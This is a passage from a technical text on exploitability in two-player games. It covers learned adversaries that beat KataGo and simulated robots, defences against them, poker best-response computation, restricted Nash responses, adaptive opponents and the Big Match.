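In the running game, Max's policy of playing up with probability 3/4 has an exploitability of 1 at A. An adversary that learns to play right gives a lower bound of 2 − 1 = 1, which is exact. If the adversary gets stuck on left, Max receives 3.23, so the bound is negative and uninformative, even though Max's policy is just as exploitable as before.

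Solving the induced MDP exactly gives the exploitability, and the residual bound from the section on saddle-point conditions gives an upper bound. Both calculations must cover every state, so in large games researchers often have only the lower bound.

The bound also requires V*, which is usually unknown. In a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and swap sides at random, V* is 0, which means a 50% chance of winning if there are no draws. For a pair of policies, V* cancels, as we saw, so training an adversary against each player gives a lower bound that doesn't require V*.

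Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how close a learned adversary gets to a true best response. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two small games where they could compute exploitability exactly, adversaries with neural networks found between 86% and 97% of it. In a larger poker game, they tested their method against three very simple policies. It found at least 99% of the exploitability for two of them, but only 69% for the policy that always calls.

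Learning an adversary is also slow. In Leduc poker, computing the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one took 150 seconds, 5 million times as long. Learning makes sense only when exact computation is infeasible.

Playing any opponent against a policy, including the hand-written opponents in the Atlatl experiment, gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. An equilibrium player often gives a bound far below the true value, as happened with "always up" in the running game. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly perfect Leduc policy against a highly exploitable one, and the nearly perfect policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

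Exploitability has another drawback in games like chess, which have no chance or hidden information. In these games, a fixed deterministic program either gets at least the value of the game against every opponent or loses to some exact sequence of moves. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness, which distinguishes the two programs but depends on the learning algorithm.

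### Winning policies with large weaknesses

Littman ran an early test of this kind in 1994, using the soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Each turn, both players choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player with the ball loses it if they try to enter the other player's square. The discount factor is 0.9.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with ordinary Q-learning and two with *minimax-Q*. Minimax-Q keeps a value for every pair of actions and replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of the matrix game. For each algorithm, one learner trained against a random player and the other against a copy of the same learner. Littman then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it.

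| Policy | Wins against a random player | Wins against a hand-written player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The policy with the best results against the two ordinary opponents won none of its completed games against its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, which a defender in this game can always block. The minimax-Q policies did much better because they can randomize. But they had not fully converged, since an equilibrium policy would break even against any challenger. Their true worst-case win rates may be below the measured 35.0% and 37.5%, because the challengers had only limited training.

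Gleave and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in neural networks that control simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these networks through self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker from the original training won 47% of the time, while Gleave and colleagues' adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

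To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse than before against the normal blocker, as expected for a player that can't see its opponent. So the adversary wins by affecting what the runner sees, not by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone isn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

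These robots were not especially skilled, so stronger policies might not have such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network trained through self-play with a search. The size of the search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own copy of AlphaZero, a program of the same type. Human players would have scored such games differently, so one could dismiss this attack as a technicality.

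Wang and colleagues therefore barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained a second adversary, using 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a weakness in KataGo's ordinary play. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

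| Visits per move by KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (passing restricted) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (passing restricted) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move can take more than an hour. The win rate measured at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 58% and 84%.

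The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't win by becoming better at Go. A counter policy can do poorly against other opponents, as "always left" can in the running game.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

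### Defending against a known attack

One defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. In the robot game, this reduced the adversary's win rate against the runner from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost much of its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

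Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they did it by lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. The defence had removed one weakness, but the runners still had others that an adversary could exploit to win most games.

KataGo's developers tried something similar in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the new versions for about half as long as they had originally trained it. After that, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

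Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically:

- KataGo's own method, with more positions and a longer training period;
- nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the victim and the victim then learned to beat that adversary;
- a different type of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from the original network's design.

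They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
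| Vision transformer | ring with little open space | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computing power as training the victim.

The nine rounds resemble the repeated counter policies of the previous section, but the victim did not simply cycle. Its training data included games from all earlier rounds, and the final victim usually beat every adversary it had trained against. However, the separately trained adversary, which had never played the earlier victims, used a variation of the same idea and beat the final victim with less than 5% of the victim's computing power.

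The defence still made attacks harder, though it did not rule them out. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, while the original attack on the undefended program had worked well at high visit counts.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. They suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks, or using methods such as PSRO.

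### When the attack fails

An adversary may score low because the victim is strong or because the adversary is weak, and researchers can often tell when the adversary is weak. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, Gleave and colleagues' adversaries won 62% and 45% of games against two of the victims, but opponents from the original training did better against both. The learned adversaries were therefore not best responses, and their win rates understate how exploitable those victims are.

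Timbers and colleagues had a similar problem in chess. Their adversary learned to beat a program trained for 50,000 steps but not the same program after 100,000 steps or more. They believe the adversary never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the adversary from a network that has already learned from the victims' games against each other. The victim's higher score may reflect real improvement, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

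In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) tried to train policies that no opponent can exploit. Their algorithm, *Nash DQN*, is a version of minimax-Q that uses a neural network. A variant trains an exploiter alongside the main player. They compared both with four established methods, including self-play and PSRO, in five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game.

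After 50,000 training games, they froze each policy and trained a new exploiter against it for 10,000 games. They did this for five training runs per method, with three exploiters per run, and reported results for the best policy of each method. The games are symmetric, so a positive score for the exploiter means the policy has a weakness.

| Exploiter's score in | Self-play | PSRO | Nash DQN | Nash DQN with exploiter |
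|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 68.9 | 85.2 | −74.6 | 36.9 |
| Double Dunk | 5.8 | 7.0 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Pong | 4.8 | 5.0 | −1.7 | 0.4 |
| Tennis | 4.4 | 3.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Surround | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Volleyball | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The large positive scores are solid evidence against the older methods. In Boxing, for example, self-play sometimes produced a policy that hides in a corner, where average opponents may never find it but an exploiter soon learns to find it.

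The negative scores are harder to interpret. In a symmetric game, an exploiter could break even by copying the policy it plays against, so a best response scores at least 0. An exploiter that scores −74.6 is therefore at least 74.6 points short of a best response. The score shows that Nash DQN's policy beats a learner with this budget, but not that the policy is unexploitable.

Ding and colleagues extended the exploiter's training to 50,000 episodes in five of the games. It then found a weakness in Double Dunk, where the shorter attack had failed against Nash DQN, but the policies in the other four games remained hard to exploit. They also tested the exploiter on two small random games whose equilibria they could compute. Against an equilibrium policy, a best response would have earned 0.29 in one game and 0.13 in the other, and the exploiter earned 0.26 and 0.04. It came close in both, but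 success in a game with a few states is weak evidence of how well it would do in Boxing.

Ding's 2026 thesis includes these experiments and extends the approach to FightLadder, a video-game benchmark that also tests how exploitable trained players are.

Weak adversaries also cause trouble during training. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on teaching humanoid robots to move reliably, argues that an attacker trained in a zero-sum game may stop improving, leaving the robot able to resist that one weak attacker but vulnerable to others. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways, in addition to the reward for lowering the robot's return. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so guarantees that depend on a single game value no longer apply. However, the attacker still faces an MDP when the robot's policy is held fixed.

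## Where the reduction changes or fails: memory, hidden information, uncertain opponents and undiscounted play

So far, the opponent has played a fixed stationary policy, the player has seen the current state, and rewards have been discounted. But some opponents remember past moves, hide their cards or change their policy, and some games have no discounting. Finding a counter policy in these cases is usually still a single-agent problem, but that problem may be larger than the induced MDP or much harder to solve, or its solution may be a poor guide to how to play.

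### Opponents who remember

In repeated matching pennies, Max wins 1 when the coins differ and loses 1 when they match. Min tosses a coin in the first round and copies Max's previous move in every later round.

The game has only one state, so a stationary policy for Max plays heads with the same probability p in every round. Max expects 0 in the first round and

2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(2p − 1)²

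in each later round, which is never more than 0. But if Max always plays the opposite of Max's own previous move, the coins differ in every round after the first, and Max earns 1 each time.

We can find this policy by solving an MDP if we add Max's previous move to the state. After the first round there are two states, "last heads" and "last tails". In each, one action earns 1 and the other loses 1, so the optimal value satisfies V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ). Max could also alternate based on the round number, but then the state has to record whether that number is odd or even.

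The same method works for any opponent with finite memory. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, describe such an opponent as an *automaton* with a finite set of internal states. The internal state determines the probabilities of the opponent's actions. After each round, the automaton moves to a new internal state, possibly at random, depending on the old one and both players' actions. Let ν(b|s,k) be the probability that Min plays b in game state s and internal state k, and let π(k'|k,a,b) be the probability that the next internal state is k'. Max then faces an MDP whose states are the pairs (s,k), with

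r(s,k,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s,k) r(s,a,b)

P(s',k'|s,k,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s,k) P(s'|s,a,b) π(k'|k,a,b)

Max has a deterministic counter policy on these pairs, although in the original game that policy uses memory. The MDP can be much larger than the game. If each player has two actions and Min remembers both players' last ten moves, Min has 4¹⁰ internal states, so the MDP has about a million times as many states as the game.

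Max also has to know the opponent's internal state. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, note that a player can work out the opponent's memory from the observed play if the memory changes deterministically. If it changes at random and in private, part of the state is hidden from Max.

### One coin toss or many

Now suppose Min tosses a coin once, before the first round, and plays the result in every round. Max again wants the coins to differ. Max expects 0 in the first round, sees Min's choice, and then earns 1 in every later round. The expected discounted total is γ/(1 − γ), or 1 when γ = 1/2. If Min instead tosses a fresh coin in every round, Max earns 0 on average whatever Max does.

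Before play starts, both opponents are equally likely to show heads or tails in any given round. An induced MDP built from these probabilities would give a value of 0 for both, which is wrong for the one who tosses only once.

Against that opponent, Max faces a *partially observed MDP*, or POMDP, because the state includes a choice that Max can't see. The usual remedy is to replace the hidden part of the state with a *belief*, the probability of each possibility given the play so far. When Min plays b in state s, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate policy νᵢ by νᵢ(b|s) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The game state and the belief together are the state of an MDP.

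In this example, the probability of "always heads" can only be 1/2, 0 or 1. Suppose instead that Min uses the first toss to choose between playing heads 90% of the time and playing tails 90% of the time. One head raises the probability of the first policy from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second head raises it to about 0.99. A tail after the first head brings it back to 0.5. The belief can now take infinitely many values, which is the main reason POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs.

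Min can also make the single toss during play. Renault cites Kuhn's theorem, by which drawing a complete plan at random before play is equivalent to some policy that randomises during play. Here, that policy tosses a coin in the first round and then repeats Min's own previous move, so it needs memory.

### Policies that share a random signal

Some learning algorithms return a *correlated* policy σ(a,b|s), which draws both players' actions jointly. For example, in matching pennies a shared signal might pick (heads, tails) or (tails, heads) with equal probability, so that Max wins every round.

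Suppose Min stops following the signal and picks actions without looking at it. We might expect Min's best response to depend on how σ links the two players' actions. But once Min ignores the signal, only Max's *marginal* policy matters:

μ(a|s) = Σ_b σ(a,b|s)

Here that is an even mix, so Min loses nothing on average by deviating. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, prove this for every two-player Markov game. Averaging the rewards and transitions over σ or μ gives the same result, so the two MDPs are identical.

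The argument fails if Min sees the signal before deviating. When the signal assigns tails to Min, Min knows that Max will play heads. Min can then play heads too and win every round.

This result also gives a way to find equilibria. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by ignoring the signal. Let μ and ν be the two marginal policies and V(σ) the value of the correlated policy. Then, for all policies μ' and ν',

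V(μ',ν) − ε ≤ V(σ) ≤ V(μ,ν') + ε

Setting μ' = μ on the left gives V(μ,ν) ≤ V(μ,ν') + 2ε, so Min gains at most 2ε by deviating from the pair (μ,ν). Setting ν' = ν on the right gives the same bound for Max. The marginals of an approximately stable correlated policy therefore form an approximate equilibrium.

With three players this can fail, even if all the rewards sum to zero. In Kalogiannis and Panageas's example, two players can each take a reward of 1/20, but if both take it at once, each then loses 1/2. A shared signal lets them take turns, which earns each 1/20 over the game. If they randomise independently with the same marginals, each gets −13/160 and could do better by changing policy. The proof above fails because a loss for one of these players is not a gain for the other.

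### Best responses in poker

In poker, the hidden part of the state is the opponent's cards. In a small example game, both players put 1 in the pot. Min holds a king, and Max holds an ace or a queen with equal probability. Max can bet 1 more or check. If Max checks, the higher card wins. If Max bets, Min either folds or calls by matching the bet.

Suppose Max always bets with an ace and bets with a queen half the time. To respond to a bet, Min needs the *reach probability* of each card, the chance that Max holds that card and bets. It is 1/2 for the ace and 1/4 for the queen.

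- If Min calls, Max expects 2 × 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.
- If Min folds, Max expects 1 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/4.

So Min should call. Min would prefer to call only against the queen, but must respond to both cards the same way. Max also loses 1 when checking with a queen, which happens a quarter of the time, so Max's policy guarantees 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The value of the game is 1/3, which Max can guarantee by betting with a third of the queens. Calling and folding are then equally good for Min.

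Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, explain how to compute a best response over a whole game tree. The program walks down the tree, tracking the reach probability of each hand the opponent could hold. At the end of each line of play, it adds up the payoffs weighted by these probabilities. On the way back up, it takes the best action wherever the responding player moves and adds up the values of the branches everywhere else.

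This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of moves. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. At three billion states per second, visiting each one once would take about ten years.

Johanson and colleagues reduced the computation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Much of the saving came from evaluating all of a player's possible hands together. The opponent can't see which hand the player holds, so the opponent's reach probabilities are the same for all of them. They estimate that this alone made the program about 110 times faster. They also merged hands that are identical except for a swap of suits, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.

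They then measured programs from a 2010 poker competition. The least exploitable one would lose 135 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game to a best response, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand. The top-ranked program would lose 300, and the winner of a separate event for total winnings would lose 399. Several programs with similar results against each other had very different worst-case losses.

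### When the model of the opponent may be wrong

A counter policy computed from a mistaken model of the opponent can do very badly. In the running game, "always up" earns Max 14/3 against "always left" but 0 against "always right", while the equilibrium policy earns 2 against both.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a compromise between an equilibrium policy and a counter policy, called the *restricted Nash response*. It is an equilibrium policy for Max in a modified game. In that game, Min follows the model for the whole game with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything, and Max doesn't see which is the case. At p = 0 a restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a counter policy to the model.

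In the running game, let the model be "always left" and p = 1/3. Max's restricted Nash response plays up with probability 8/15 on the first visit to A and returns at C. If play returns to A, Max always plays up from then on. Play returns only if Min has played left, and a free Min starts with left only 2/9 of the time in the modified game's equilibrium. A return therefore raises the probability that Min is following the model from 1/3 to 9/13.

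| Max's policy | Against "always left" | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 2 | 2 |
| Restricted Nash response, p = 1/3 | 112/45 ≈ 2.49 | 28/15 ≈ 1.87 |
| Counter policy to "always left" | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 | 0 |

To check the guarantee, suppose Min plays right at once. Max then gets 4 × 7/15 = 28/15. If Min plays left first and right on the return, Max gets 3.5 × 8/15, which is also 28/15. Max's guarantee therefore falls by about 0.13, while its payoff against the model rises by about 0.49. Memory helps here, because a stationary policy that plays up with probability 8/15 on every visit has the same guarantee but earns only 28/13, about 2.15, against "always left".

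Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with at least the same guarantee earns more against the model. When Min is free, Min plays a counter policy, so a policy μ earns

p × [what μ earns against the model] + (1 − p) × [the guarantee of μ]

in the modified game. The restricted Nash response maximises this sum. A policy with at least the same guarantee and higher earnings against the model would have a larger sum, which is impossible.

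The researchers tested the method on Texas hold'em programs, typically building each model from 5 million observed hands. They chose p so that each response was exploitable for about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows the results for a weak program called A60, in the same units.

| Policy | Against A60 | Average against the seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | 2,170 | −472 |
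| Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | 93 | 51 |

Against A60, the restricted Nash response wins about a quarter as much as the best response, but it avoids the best response's heavy losses against the other programs. The near-equilibrium policy wins more against those other programs, so the restricted response is the better choice only if A60 or a similar program is a likely opponent.

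The researchers also built a player that switches between four restricted Nash responses based on how well each is doing. It won more than the near-equilibrium policy did against two programs for which it had no model. A similar player built from ordinary best responses did poorly against them.

### Opponents who adapt

An opponent may also change policy during play. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of an opponent who plays K games of rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock in the first half and paper in the second. A player who always chooses paper wins K/2 games and draws the rest, while an equilibrium player breaks even on average.

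A learner's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In a repeated matrix game, some algorithms bring their average regret per game towards zero against any opponent. In a game with states, doing this can take exponentially long.

Suppose each episode has H steps and the learner has two actions at each step. The opponent concedes a reward at the end only if the learner has played one secret sequence of actions. The policy that plays this sequence is simple, but a learner has to try on the order of 2ᴴ sequences to find it, or about a billion when H = 30.

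Liu and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound on regret, even when the game has a constant number of states and actions and the opponent's history-dependent policy never changes. An opponent who remembers the entire history can simulate any POMDP by choosing each new observation with the correct probability given that history. Learning to respond to such an opponent is therefore at least as hard as learning to act in an arbitrary POMDP.

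The problem remains even if the opponent has no memory within an episode. A similar bound holds when the opponent draws one of H memoryless policies at random for each episode. If the opponent reveals the policy after each episode, the learner's regret against the best memoryless policy grows only like √K over K episodes, so the average regret shrinks to zero.

Even then, the computation can be intractable. Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rules and that the opponent draws from a short, known list of policies. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret in this setting, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. It is hard to find one memoryless policy that does best on average against the whole list, although finding a counter policy to any single policy on it is easy.

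Aiming only for the game value is much easier. A player who knows the rules can use an equilibrium policy, whose guarantee also holds against adaptive opponents. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* shows that, in several kinds of symmetric game, a learner can approach the value without seeing any payoffs, though it must know the transition probabilities and observe the opponent's actions.

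### The Big Match

Without discounting, a player may care about the average reward per round over the long run. The *Big Match*, a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how much difference this can make. In each round, Min secretly chooses heads or tails and Max guesses which. A correct guess earns Max 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Once Max guesses heads, the players make no more choices, and Max receives that round's payoff in every later round.

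| | Min chooses heads | Min chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Max guesses heads** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| **Max guesses tails** | 0, play continues | 1, play continues |

Min can hold Max to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. Now let Max use a stationary policy that guesses heads with probability x. Min still faces an ordinary MDP, and its solution depends only on whether x is zero:

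- If x = 0, Min always chooses heads, and Max earns 0 in every round.
- If x is positive, Min always chooses tails. Max earns 1 per round for a while, about 1/x rounds on average, but sooner or later guesses heads and then gets 0 forever.

The long-run average is 0 in both cases, so every stationary policy of Max guarantees 0. The reduction to an MDP works here, and *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) notes that it works for stationary policies in general, but Max has no good stationary policy in this game.

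With discounting, Max does have a best policy, which guesses heads with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) and guarantees 1/2 per round in averaged units. For γ = 0.99, the probability is 1/101. If we keep that policy but raise γ to 0.9999, its guarantee drops to about 0.01, because the rounds after a wrong guess of heads now far outweigh the good rounds before it. As γ approaches 1, the best policy approaches "never guess heads", which guarantees nothing.

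Letting the probability of heads depend on the round number doesn't help. For any such policy and any small δ, there is a round N such that Max's first guess of heads comes after round N with probability less than δ. Min chooses tails through round N and heads afterwards. If Max guesses heads by round N, the guess is wrong. If Max never guesses heads, every guess after round N is wrong. Max can get a positive long-run average only if the first guess of heads comes after round N, which has probability less than δ.

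Even so, the value of the game is 1/2. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that Max can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as desired by reacting to Min's past choices. Renault gives a policy that does this. Let m be the number of times Min has chosen tails minus the number of times Min has chosen heads, and fix a whole number M. In each round, Max guesses heads with probability

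1/(m + M + 1)²

With M = 9, the probability that Max guesses heads starts at 1/100. After five heads in a row it is 1/25, and after nine it is 1, so Min loses if it keeps choosing heads. While Min chooses tails, Max earns 1 per round and guesses heads less and less often. Even if Min chooses tails forever, the chance that Max ever makes the losing guess is less than 1/M. The policy guarantees an average of M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9.

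To find a counter policy to this Max, Min has to include m in the state. Because m can grow without limit, the MDP has infinitely many states. Some growth is unavoidable if Min can see Max's memory. Hansen and colleagues prove that no policy with a finite, publicly visible memory guarantees Max a positive average in the Big Match. They also show that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a near-optimal policy whose number of memory states grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

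Grand-Clément and Vieille point out that if Max knows Min's policy is stationary, Max can secure an expected long-run average of 1/2 by guessing heads with probability 1/2 in the first round and always guessing tails afterwards. If Min chooses heads with probability y, Max expects a long-run average of y after guessing heads in the first round and 1 − y after guessing tails, which averages 1/2. But a Min who isn't restricted to stationary policies can choose tails once and heads forever after, which reduces Max's long-run average to 0.

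The definition of the long-run average can also matter when the running average never settles. Neyman considers averaging rules that give the same result when all payoffs shift by one round, such as averages over longer and longer blocks of rounds that start later and later. He constructs one such rule under which Max can't guarantee more than 0 in the Big Match, even with unlimited memory, and Min can't hold Max below 1/2, so the game has no value. But in a finite MDP, some stationary policy is optimal under all these rules.

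Several kinds of game avoid these difficulties because both players have optimal stationary policies for the long-run average. Neyman lists turn-based games, games in which one player controls all the transitions, and *irreducible* games, where play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do.
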